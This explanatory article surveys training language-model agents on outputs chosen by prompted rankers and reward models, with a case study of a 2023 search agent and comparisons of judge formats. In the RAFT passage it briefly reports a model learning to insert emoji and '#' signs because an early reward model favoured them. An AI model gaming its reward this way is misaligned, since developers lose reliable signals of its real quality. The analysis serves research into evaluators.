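# Ranking agent trajectories with a reward model that has had no task-specific training

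## Agents, reward models and training on a model's own outputs

A language model agent is a program that connects a language model to outside tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and uses the model's text to decide which tool to call next. Developers can improve an agent by training it on good runs. People can select these runs, but this is slow and somewhat expensive because one run may contain dozens of steps. Alternatively, the agent can produce several attempts, a second, general-purpose language model with no training for the task can rank them, and the developers can train the agent on the highest-ranked ones. This method needs no human labels, but the rankings must be right often enough, because the agent is trained to imitate any bad run that is selected by mistake.

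### The agent loop

One popular design for such agents is ReAct, short for "reason and act". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts (free-form reasoning) and actions (commands to a tool). After each action, the tool returns an observation, the program adds it to the text in front of the model, and the cycle repeats. Their question-answering agent had three commands: search for a Wikipedia page and get the first five sentences, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. A thought adds text that later steps can use but has no effect on the outside world.

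In reinforcement learning notation, the agent at time t has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which contains the observations and actions so far. A policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. For a language model agent, the policy is the model, and training changes its probabilities.

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023), in *ReST meets ReAct*, wrote it into a prompt for a Google search agent. The question is "What did Jim Betts' competitor in the 1980 election achieve in 1962?", and the run goes like this:

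1. Search for "who was Jim Betts competitor in 1980". The tool returns a Wikipedia passage about Betts, an Ohio politician.
2. Summarise the result: the competitor was John Glenn.
3. Search for "John Glenn achievements 1982".
4. Select nothing from the results, and note that the year should have been 1962.
5. Search for "John Glenn achievements 1962". The tool returns a Britannica passage.
6. Summarise: Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth.
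7. Stop searching.
8. Write the answer.

A trajectory is the full record of the question, reasoning, actions and observations. Each of the eight model outputs is a step. If the model samples several versions of step 3 before the program commits to one, each version is a candidate.

### Judging the outcome and judging the steps

The final answer about Glenn is correct, so a judge that looks only at outcomes accepts the run. A judge that grades each step should mark down step 3, which has the wrong year and wastes a search. The wasted search hardly affects the person who asked, but a developer who keeps the whole run as a successful training example also trains the agent to write step 3. A run can also go wrong at the last step after seven good ones, and an outcome judge then discards the good steps along with the bad one.

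Yao and colleagues read 50 correct-answer trajectories from ReAct and 50 from a model that reasoned without tools, all on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document. They found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of the ReAct trajectories and 14% of the others, but these rates are rough because they represent only three and seven trajectories. Among 50 ReAct trajectories marked wrong, 29% had reached the right answer in words that did not match the reference. The evaluator was an exact text match against an answer key, and its error rates don't carry over to a prompted judge. They do show that an answer key can accept trajectories with invented reasoning or facts and reject correct answers.

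Process judgments are in short supply. Aksitov and colleagues point out that training on steps takes far more labelled data than training on outcomes, and that people find it hard to say what the best multi-step path would have been. Many open-ended questions also have no answer key. A prompted model might supply the missing judgments.

### Trained reward models and prompted ones

A reward model is any model whose output developers treat as a measure of how good a step or trajectory is. The ordinary kind learns from human preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those picks to numerical scores:

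P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score for one prompt changes no prediction. A score of 4 on the Betts question therefore can't be compared with a score of 6 on another question, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, call such comparisons meaningless for this reason. They trained a reward model with three billion parameters on some 112,000 preference pairs from chat conversations, and it agreed with the annotators on about 75% of held-out pairs. A larger version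 reached about 82%. An earlier version favoured responses with emoji and the "#" sign, and the model being trained soon inserted both at random in its text. The team noticed because the selected samples became less varied, and then cleaned or deleted the affected samples.

A zero-shot ranker needs no preference data for the task. Developers prompt an instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow written requests) with the task so far, the candidates and a description of what counts as good, and it ranks the candidates. They don't update its weights for the task, and they can change the criteria by editing the description. The 2023 Google search agent used this method to rank steps.

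A reward model trained on preference pairs usually has a measured accuracy on held-out pairs, such as the 75% above. Nobody knows the accuracy of a prompted ranker until someone collects labels and tests it. The 75% can't stand in for that measurement because it comes from a trained model scoring chat replies.

For tasks with a definite answer, much of the field has since moved from learned Bradley–Terry scores to verifiers that check whether the final answer is correct. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this shift as coming after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained for long reasoning. A verifier needs an answer to check against, so open-ended questions remain a problem.

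### Sampling, selecting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to use an evaluator is self-training by selection. The model produces outputs, the evaluator ranks or filters them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the selected outputs. This fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the selected text. The improved model then produces the next batch. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 established this approach, and they differ mainly in which outputs they keep.

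In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the result as though there had been no hint. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model to limit overfitting. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reached 72.5%, compared with 36.6% for the same model with worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

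The method assumes that reasoning behind a right answer is better than reasoning behind a wrong one. But CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a blind guess passes the filter about a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to collect more data, more right answers came with wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working became meaningless.

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) fine-tunes a model on those of its own outputs that score above a threshold. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation, using Metric X, a trained reward model that rates a translation without seeing a human reference. A "Grow" stage samples many translations of each sentence. Several "Improve" stages then fine-tune on the same pool with a rising threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9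 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each stage uses fewer, higher-scoring translations. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward, on a scale of 100, rose from 70.9 after supervised training to 77.8 with one Grow stage and 83.1 with two. Human raters, however, judged one Grow stage best. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on.

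In RAFT ("Reward rAnked FineTuning"), Dong and colleagues sampled K responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-reward response to each, and repeated this until the reward levelled off. Only the order of the rewards within a prompt matters, so their scale is irrelevant. RAFT also held up better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when the team added random noise to the rewards. The noise sometimes promoted a second-best response, but the selected responses were still well above the model's average. Because the test added artificial noise to a trained reward model's scores, the result can't be assumed to apply to a prompted ranker with a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, whose mistakes would all favour the same kind of response.

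Suppose a model answers the Betts question four times and a reward model scores the answers 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.78. ReST keeps two of them with a threshold of 0.7 and none with a threshold of 0.8. RAFT keeps the answer that scored 0.78 because it ranks highest. STaR normally draws a single answer and keeps it if it matches the key. If all four answers are bad, a high enough threshold discards the question, but RAFT still keeps one as a training example. A zero-shot ranker does the same unless its prompt lets it reject every candidate.

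The methods overlap. According to *Beyond Human Data* (2023), when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, every threshold in between selects the same examples, so ReST's rising threshold becomes a single correctness filter, much like STaR's. In 2024 researchers extended these methods to search and to agents, but still relied on a trained evaluator or an answer key. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) used a trained step-level reward model to guide a tree search through reasoning, and *Re-ReST* (2024) trained language agents with a model that repairs failed attempts, assuming ground-truth feedback is available during training.

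### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the examples come from the current model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that, strictly, this means collecting fresh samples after every update. That takes a lot of compute, so developers usually make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly older model, so training is off-policy. A common correction weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and clips the ratio to limit each token's influence on the update.

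Xiong and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model on three mathematics benchmarks and found that the correction, weighting and clipping, raised RAFT's average score from 52.3% to 56.1%. Group-relative training (GRPO), which also learns from samples that did worse than their group, scored 56.3%. RAFT learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it. Training only on winning samples quickly made the model's outputs less varied, which left fewer new solutions for it to find.

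*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of winners-only training, but its evidence is uneven. On English mathematics benchmarks, RAFT lowered the average score of a model with half a billion parameters from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. With 1.5 billion parameters the gap nearly vanished, at 36.0% for RAFT and 37.3% for GRPO. The paper concludes that negative feedback is essential, which looks right on these numbers for the smallest model but much less certain for the others. Both studies rewarded answers by checking them against a key, so they show the effect of discarding the losers but not the effect of choosing the wrong winner.

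### Choosing a sample by default

An agent that samples several candidates at each step has to continue with one of them, and the cheapest criterion is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model that produced it:

perplexity(y | x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}))

The sum runs over the n tokens (word pieces) of the output y. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; at 0.9, it is about 1.1. Picking the candidate with the lowest perplexity requires no second model, because the model that generated the candidates already computed the probabilities. But this method selects the most predictable text, which may be a fluent query with the wrong year.

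Suppose that at step 3 of the Betts run, the model had sampled four queries, one of them with the correct year. The agent uses perplexity to select "John Glenn achievements 1982" and continues from there. Later, a ranker takes the context and all four recorded queries as input and ranks the one with 1962 highest. The developers add that query to the training data as the right continuation of steps 1 and 2. This is off-policy selection, which changes what the agent learns from but leaves the detour through 1982 in the recorded run. The distinction hardly arises with one-shot answers, as in RAFT or ReST, because there is no later step to steer. For an agent, off-policy selection lets developers re-rank old runs without repeating any searches, but they don't find out whether the preferred query would have led to a better answer.

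## An early case: a search agent trained on a prompted model's rankings

The Google search agent that supplied the Betts example is an early case of the whole method. A prompted model ranked the agent's candidate steps, and the steps it ranked highest became training data. Aksitov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind released the work in December 2023, and it appeared the following year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models are three years old and the scores are outdated, but the team printed its full ranking prompt and described each stage of the pipeline. A reader can therefore follow a ranking from the prompt into the training data and consider how much of the final result it could have caused.

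### The agent and its recorded candidates

The agent answers open-ended questions with a paragraph that cites web pages. At each turn it decides whether it needs more information. If it does, it writes a Google query and summarises the results, typically three snippets. If not, it stops searching, drafts an answer and checks the draft twice, once for relevance to the question and once for support in the snippets. The program allows at most ten searches.

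Aksitov and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of step, with five to nine worked examples in each. The prompts are Python code, and the model continues the code, which makes its output easy for a program to parse. Of the models they tried, only PaLM 2-L, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, could do this consistently, so they used it to generate all the training data, including the data for the smaller models.

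The agent's memory is a field in the prompt called PAST_ACTIONS, which lists every search, summary and thought so far. The model receives this list at every step, so a bad query stays in its prompt until the run ends.

At each step PaLM 2-L produces four samples, and the program continues with the one that has the lowest perplexity. The other three remain available for the ranker.

### The ranking prompt

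The ranker is an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L. It is the same size as the model behind the agent, which in the first round was the plain pretrained version. The prompt covers a single step and has four parts, in this order:

1. Instructions for the rater.
2. Everything the agent had as input at that step, under the heading "Model Can See".
3. Four candidate outputs, numbered 1 to 4.
4. Instructions for the reply.

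The short rater instructions give the goal as filtering bad actions out of the fine-tuning data. They define good behaviour as producing "relevant and grounded answers with minimal steps", and count anything that deviates from this as bad. An output with an empty element, such as a missing thought, is automatically bad. The reply instructions add that the ranker must not assume the agent knows anything beyond its input.

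The reply has three lines: an explanation of why one output is best, the number of that output, and a ranking of the candidates. For step 3 of the Betts run, a good reply might explain that output 2 searches for the year in the question, name output 2 as the best, and rank the outputs 2, 4, 1, 3. The explanation comes first, so the model generates its reasons before its choice. Training uses only the top-ranked output.

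The ranking prompt is the only prompt in the system with no worked examples, so the model is a zero-shot ranker in the strict sense. The prompt also contains no reference answer and nothing from later in the run, although the run is complete by then and the outcome of the candidate chosen by perplexity is recorded. Leaving out the later steps puts the four candidates on an equal footing, since only the chosen one has a recorded continuation.

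The reply format doesn't suit the stated goal of filtering out bad actions, because the ranker must always pick a best candidate and can't reject all four. The ranker also never compares whole runs, and steps from a run with a wrong final answer enter the training data like any others. Aksitov and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the model can learn from the good steps in a failed run. Not filtering by final answer also lets them train on questions that have no single correct answer.

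Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, used off-the-shelf models to choose among the commands an agent might run in a computer terminal. Under their prompt, as under the 2023 one, the model has to choose. It picks the candidate most likely to make genuine progress and penalizes those that repeat a failed action or submit too early. Their prompt leaves out the reasoning behind each candidate, so the model compares only the commands. The 2023 prompt includes the reasoning, and a candidate with an excellent query but an empty thought counts as bad.

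### From a ranking to a training example

The ranker's choice enters the training data through this procedure:

1. The agent completes a run, continuing at every step with the lowest-perplexity sample.
2. A program splits the run into steps. Each step becomes one training example, with the agent's input at that point and the output it should learn to write.
3. The ranker compares the four recorded candidates for that step.
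4. If its favourite differs from the perplexity choice, the favourite replaces the output in that example.
5. The developers fine-tune a model on all the examples.

Aksitov and colleagues write that they "mainly" worked this way, so there may have been exceptions. They don't print a converted run, so the table below is an inference from the procedure, applied to the Betts question. In that case, the ranker ranks the query with 1962 above the one with 1982, which the agent ran.

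| Example made from | Past actions in the input | Output to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Search for Betts's competitor; summary naming John Glenn | Search "John Glenn achievements 1962" (the ranker's choice) |
| Step 4 | The same, then search "John Glenn achievements 1982" | Select nothing; note that the year should be 1962 |
| Step 5 | The same, then the empty selection and the note | Search "John Glenn achievements 1962" |
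| Step 8 | The whole run, including both searches | The answer about orbiting the Earth |

The 1982 query is no longer among the outputs, so the model isn't trained to write it at step 3. But the query is still in the input of every later example, from step 4 through the answer and the two self-checks. The examples from steps 3 and 4 no longer belong to the same run, because the agent searches for 1962 at step 3 but the input at step 4 shows that it has just searched for 1982.

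The other consequence is that the record usually doesn't show whether the preferred action would have worked. This is easier to miss because in this run the agent happened to try the preferred query two steps later, and it worked. Suppose one of the four candidates at step 3 had been to stop searching, with the thought that Glenn famously orbited the Earth in 1962. Because the prompt asks for minimal steps, a careless ranker might put this candidate first, even though the fact appears nowhere in the agent's input. The training data would then include an example of stopping after one search. The recorded run, however, went on to find the Britannica passage and ended with a well-sourced answer, so nothing in it would show that the agent would have had no source to cite if it had stopped.

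### Replacing an action without rerunning the agent

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a classical imitation learning algorithm, deliberately builds training examples that combine a history from one source with a correct action from another. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied it to coding agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. An agent that trains only on a teacher's clean runs gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes create. This mismatch, called covariate shift, can in the worst case make the imitation error grow with the square of the number of steps. DAgger reduces the growth to linear by letting the student act and then having the teacher supply the action it would have taken at each point the student reached.

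In the version by Li and colleagues, either the student or the teacher takes each turn, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks over time. The student is trained to match the teacher's action at every turn, including the turns the student took. An eight-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 26.2% for the best of the other training methods they compared.

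By this argument, the 1982 query is useful in the input of step 4 because the agent practises recovering from its own mistake. But the argument only partly covers the 2023 system. Li and colleagues took their targets from a stronger model, while the ranker could only pick one of the agent's own four samples. The histories also all came from PaLM 2-L, so only PaLM 2-L practised recovering from its own mistakes. The two smaller models practised recovering from PaLM 2-L's.

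Other researchers have executed the preferred action and continued from its result. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), an expert model takes over a student's run at a random turn, and the environment responds to each of the expert's actions. In *Co-ReAct* (2026), Kang, Zhang and colleagues needed rankings of search actions to train another model. They had several judges from different model families rank four shuffled candidates, executed the winner, and added its search results to the history before sampling the next four.

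In *PRInTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) went further and estimated how much a step changes the agent's chance of answering correctly. They ran the agent to the end several times from the point before the step and several times from the point after it, then compared how many final answers were correct. If four of eight runs succeed from before the step and six of eight from after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 50% to 75%. This would settle the case of the agent that stops too early. However, it requires an answer key and a great many searches, and ranking recorded candidates was attractive because it avoided both.

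Replacement actions are easier to check in some tasks. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse disaster data, also replaces erroneous recorded actions with better ones as fine-tuning targets, but it requires each replacement to be verifiable against the task's schema, a state-validation program, and reference files. Search queries have no such validator, so the 2023 system had only the ranker's output as evidence that a replacement was better.

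It may be risky to repair the mismatch by writing the ranker's choice into the later histories too, so that the whole record shows a search for 1962. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through a task, after the agent had saved a wrong value, and let another model finish. When they edited the history to show the agent saving the correct value but left the wrong value in place, the second model got 44% of the remaining items right, down from 50% with the original history. When they instead left the error visible and added a truthful note with the correct value, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length.

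The experiment involves no training and concerns agents at work whose actions change stored data, which a Google search does not do. For a search agent, the equivalent harm would be a history that pairs a query for 1962 with the useless results for 1982, which might teach the model that good queries fail. Aksitov and colleagues left the old action in place, which at least keeps every action in the history paired with the response it really got.

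### Two generations of training

The team took 500 random questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA and three collections of Reddit questions covering general explanations, history and science. It did not use the answers. The prompted PaLM 2-L produced one run for each of the 2,000 questions, and these runs yielded 17,970 training examples, about nine per run. If the ranker handled every step, it made roughly 18,000 choices. Aksitov and colleagues report no check of these choices against human judgment.

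They fine-tuned three sizes of PaLM 2 (large, small and extra small) on the result. They then ran the fine-tuned large model on each question four times, which gave 8,000 runs and 72,424 examples for training a second generation of all three models. They stopped there and left open how many more rounds would have helped.

Apart from the worked examples in the prompts, the questions were the main human contribution to the training data, and later systems no longer need people to write them. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write questions and another to answer them with a search engine. Both start from the same base model and use no human-annotated data. The resulting agents match or beat fully supervised agents on several question-answering benchmarks.

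The main test in 2023 was Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require two facts and that Google could not answer directly, at least when its creators wrote them. One asks for the maximum airspeed of the third fastest bird. *Dr. Free* (2026) still includes Bamboogle among its seven benchmarks and scores it by exact match. The 2023 agent wrote paragraph-length answers, which exact match can't score, so Aksitov and colleagues had the pretrained PaLM 2-L decide whether each answer implied the reference answer. They ran every question ten times, and the figures below are average accuracies in per cent.

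| Training data | Extra small | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | – | – | 70.3 |
| Pilot of 500 runs, filtered by people | 44.7 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| First generation | 54.4 | 61.9 | 74.0 |
| Second generation | 65.9 | 69.7 | 76.1 |

The large model gained 5.8 points in all. The standard error of that gain is about 1.2 points, based on the reported spread between runs, so luck in the agent's sampling is unlikely to explain it. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of questions, however. Bamboogle was also the validation set, which the team used to pick the sampling temperature and training checkpoints and to decide whether to go on to another generation.

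The extra small model's jump from 54.4% to 65.9% is the most striking result in the table, but calling it "self-improvement" is slightly misleading because this model generated none of the data. It learned from the large model's runs, and the second batch came from a better teacher. The size of that batch mattered less than the better teacher. With one run per question, which kept the amount of data almost the same as in the first generation, the extra small model reached 63.4%. Two runs per question gave 65.6%, and four added almost nothing.

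To guard against overfitting to Bamboogle, the team wrote 100 harder questions, called BamTwoogle, and used them only for the final evaluation. People graded one run of each model on both sets.

| Model | Bamboogle, human grading (%) | BamTwoogle, human grading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, prompted only | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| Large, second generation | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Small, second generation | 68.0 | 63.0 |
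| Extra small, second generation | 67.2 | 63.0 |

The large model gained seven correct answers on Bamboogle and six on BamTwoogle. Those 13 questions out of 225 are an improvement of about six percentage points, with a standard error of roughly four if the two runs count as independent samples. The automatic scores also improved, but the human grading alone is weak evidence of a gain. Aksitov and colleagues describe the two smaller fine-tuned models as comparable to the prompted large one. They were comparable on Bamboogle, but both were five points behind on the fresh questions in BamTwoogle. Both are far smaller than the large model, and the extra small one has about a hundredth of its parameters.

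### How much the ranker contributed

The experiments don't isolate the ranker's effect, so the improvement in the table could have come mostly from something other than good rankings.

The study doesn't compare the ranker with perplexity alone. The pilot comes closest, since it used the perplexity choices as training targets. Without any human filtering, the pilot data brought the extra small model to 47.2%, against 54.4% for the first generation. But the first generation also had four times as many runs and drew questions from two additional sources, so the ranker, the extra runs or the new sources might account for the seven-point difference. Comparing the first generation with the second doesn't isolate the ranker's effect either, because the procedure applies the ranker in both and changes the model that generated the runs.

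The missing experiment would have been fairly easy to run, since it needs no new searches. The team could have turned the same 2,000 recorded runs into two training sets, one using the perplexity choices and one using the ranker's, and fine-tuned the extra small model on each. A third set, with a random choice among the four candidates, would have shown whether selection mattered at all. Even a count of how often the ranker and perplexity selected different samples would be informative, because the ranker can't have made much difference if it nearly always picked the same sample as perplexity.

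Two later studies of terminal agents address a related question without training the agent on a prompted model's choices. They compare an agent that takes a single sample at each step with one that executes a prompted model's choice among several. In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), an agent model with nine billion parameters completed 50.0% of the tasks on its own. It completed 49.3% when the same model, without further training, chose from four candidate actions, and 64.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, made the choice. The samples clearly included better actions, but the weaker model mostly failed to pick them out.

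Bhandari and colleagues used only selectors stronger than the agent. With four candidates, one agent improved from 47.5% to 52.8% and a more capable one from 73.3% to 77.9%. The runs also became about 40% shorter. Off-policy selection can't shorten the recorded runs, though an agent might learn from the new targets to produce shorter ones.

The 2023 ranker was the same size as the agent, so the closest match among these results is the one with no gain. That is a reason to doubt that the ranker did much, but it is not conclusive. The ranker had instruction tuning and the first-round agent did not, the tasks are quite different, and a choice too weak to help during a run might still help slightly when averaged over 18,000 training examples. The baselines also differ, since both later studies start from a single sample, while Aksitov and colleagues started from the lowest-perplexity sample of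 four, which may be a stronger or weaker default.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between automatic and human scores on Bamboogle across a varied set of agents. The automatic scores came from the model that graded final answers, which had the reference answer and five worked examples in its prompt and had to decide whether one text implied another. The ranker had to judge an unfinished run without a reference answer, so the correlation does not measure how often it chose well.

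The grader's 0.98 is a correlation between the average scores of whole agents, so it doesn't measure how often individual verdicts are right. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of only about eleven agents. If a grader got one verdict in ten wrong, for right and wrong answers alike, agents with true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% would score 50%, 58% and 66%. Those scores lie on a straight line against the true accuracies, so the correlation would be 1.0 despite the errors. The grader is good enough for comparing agents that are far apart. The correlation between the two rank orders was lower, at 0.83, so agents with similar scores sometimes changed places.

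### When people removed the bad steps

One ablation tests selection directly by having team members read the pilot data and remove bad examples. They removed about 30%, for flaws such as an unhelpful query, an empty thought or a summary that missed important information. The pilot examples had been chosen by perplexity, so this figure also gives a rough idea of how much a ranker could fix. The extra small model scored 47.2% after training on the full pilot data and 44.7% after training on the cleaned version.

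The drop surprised Aksitov and colleagues, who offer two possible reasons. Filtering cut the data from 4,518 examples to 3,015, which may have left too few for the model to learn the prompt format. And the filter removed only the example in which the agent wrote the bad step, so the step often remained in the PAST_ACTIONS field of later examples from the same run.

They tested neither explanation, and the effect may not be real. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, based on the spread between evaluation runs, and that excludes the randomness of training. Removing a third of the examples at random and training again would have tested the first explanation. They also don't raise a third possible explanation. Bad steps probably cluster in hard situations, so filtering out those examples also removes practice at those situations.

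The explanation about surviving bad steps has some indirect support. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into the histories of agents solving household tasks in a text simulation, without changing the agents' situation or remaining number of moves. This lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. So an agent does worse while working if its history contains failures, but this doesn't show that it learns worse from such histories. By the DAgger argument, it might learn better. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a later filtering experiment with coding agents, kept erroneous steps in the history but excluded them from the training targets, and gained more than two points.

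Of the two explanations, only the one about surviving bad steps could apply to the ranker. Replacing an action leaves the number of examples unchanged and keeps the hard situations in the data, now with a possibly better response. The old action stays in the later histories either way.

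## Single scores, pairwise choices and group rankings

The 2023 ranker ranked four candidates, but training used only the top one. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every run. A judge with no task-specific training can score runs one at a time, using a yes-or-no question, a numeric rating or a checklist. It can also compare runs in pairs or as a whole group. The format affects the cost and the number of ties, and it determines whether the training signal can show that every run in a group failed.

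### Scoring one run at a time

An early method takes the reward from a single word. Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, gave an instruction-tuned model a text and a question such as "Is this movie review positive?" The reward came from the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" as the next word (logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities):

r = exp(v_yes) / (exp(v_yes) + exp(v_no))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two answers in place of two responses. Gallego first tried the "Yes" logit alone, but optimising for it also raised the logits of related tokens, including "No", and the policy soon collapsed. To discourage repetitive text, Gallego averaged in the score from a second question, "Is this text too repetitive?", with "No" as the good answer. After training, GPT-2's film reviews scored 0.99 on a separate sentiment classifier, up from 0.59. Because the judge generates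 no text, the method takes little compute, but the judge can't work through a long trajectory before answering, and developers need access to its logits.

For a numeric rating, the prompt asks for a score, for example from 0 to 10, and a program reads it from the reply. Similar runs get similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for travel planning and web research. They report that scores bunched between 0.8 and 0.9 as an agent improved. When they scored the same runs repeatedly, the scores for one run varied about as much as the scores of different runs. Their published example covers one query, so it is unclear how often this happens.

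A checklist breaks the rating into yes-or-no criteria:

r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here z_k is 1 if the run meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. A checklist for the Betts question might give 3 points for naming John Glenn, 5 for the orbit, 2 for citing a source and −4 for an unsupported claim. A run that has both facts right, cites nothing and adds an unsupported claim scores (3 + 5 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

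*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) applies an unweighted version to agent runs, with the share of criteria met as the reward. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports relative gains of up to 31% over judges that give a direct rating. But someone has to write the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used checklists written by people, with about 10 criteria per general question and 18 per expert question. A criterion such as "names John Glenn" contains part of the answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) generates the checklist automatically, once per prompt, but a model that lacks that fact can't write the criterion.

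### Comparing runs

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used pairwise choices to train agents to refuse harmful tasks and complete harmless ones. The judge, GPT-4o, read two complete runs of the same task and chose the better one or called a tie. Each run is compared with every other run in its group, and its reward is the total of one point for each win and half a point for each tie. A group of n runs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for their groups of four. If A beats the other three, B and C tie, and both of them beat D, the rewards are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. If every pair ties, every run gets 1.5.

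Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight runs and 120 for 16, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried tournaments. In their preferred design, each run is compared with one that the agent produced without random sampling, and the results seed a knockout bracket. This takes 2n − 2 comparisons for n runs, or 14 for eight. Judges preferred travel plans from an agent trained this way to a set of reference plans in 32.5% of decided cases, almost the same as the 32.9% for an agent trained on all 28 comparisons. Skipping the bracket halved the number of comparisons but lowered the win rate to 27.8%.

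A judge can also read the whole group at once. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool from 2025 whose name stands for "Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards", works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times. OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts.
2. A program finds the text that all the runs share at the start, such as identical instructions, and keeps one copy.
3. The judge receives all the runs in one prompt, with a general scoring rubric. The agent's own instructions tell it what the goal was.
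4. For each run, the judge writes an explanation and then a score from 0 to 1 for how well the run achieved the goal.
5. GRPO uses the scores directly as rewards.

In OpenPipe's toy example, the task is to tell a joke about computers. The judge gives 0.9 to a joke about computers crashing parties, 0.5 to a plainer pun and 0.1 to a fact about the colour of the sky.

OpenPipe, the developer of RULER, reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of four tasks. A slight lead on three tasks, reported by the developer, is weak evidence that a judge without task-specific training can generally replace a good hand-written reward. OpenPipe also gives slightly conflicting advice on group size, warning that very large groups can confuse the judge but suggesting larger groups as a remedy for inconsistent rankings.

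The table below compares the formats for a group of four runs and a checklist of ten criteria. "Runs read" is the total number of full runs the judge has to process, which reflects the compute required better than the number of calls does.

| Format | Calls | Runs read | Ties | Comparable across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 4 | 4 | Rare | Partly, if the question is the same |
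| Numeric rating | 4 | 4 | Common | Only if the judge is equally strict on each task |
| Checklist, one criterion per call | 40 | 40 | Common with few criteria | Only if the checklists are equally strict |
| Pairwise choice, one order | 6 | 12 | If the prompt allows them | No |
| Pairwise choice, both orders | 12 | 24 | If the prompt allows them, or if the two verdicts conflict | No |
| Whole group in one prompt | 1 | 4 | Possible with scores, impossible with a strict ranking | No |

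Comparing runs with the whole-group prompt takes the least compute, as long as all four fit in the judge's context. Its scores are the hardest to interpret outside the group, because a 0.9 may only mean that the other runs were worse. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, offers a relative mode that forces a strict ranking of the group and an absolute mode that scores each run alone.

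### Order effects

When a judge compares runs, the order in which it reads them often decides the result. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders and allowing no ties. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, so swapping the summaries changed the winner. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article, which was the first summary when the article was at the top of the prompt and the second when it was at the bottom.

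These pairs were hard to tell apart because the summaries had the same length budget and nearly the same content. But four candidates sampled from one policy for the same step can be just as alike, so the problem probably carries over to ranking agent steps. The exact rates may not carry over, because all four judges date from 2024 or 2025 and stronger models may be more consistent.

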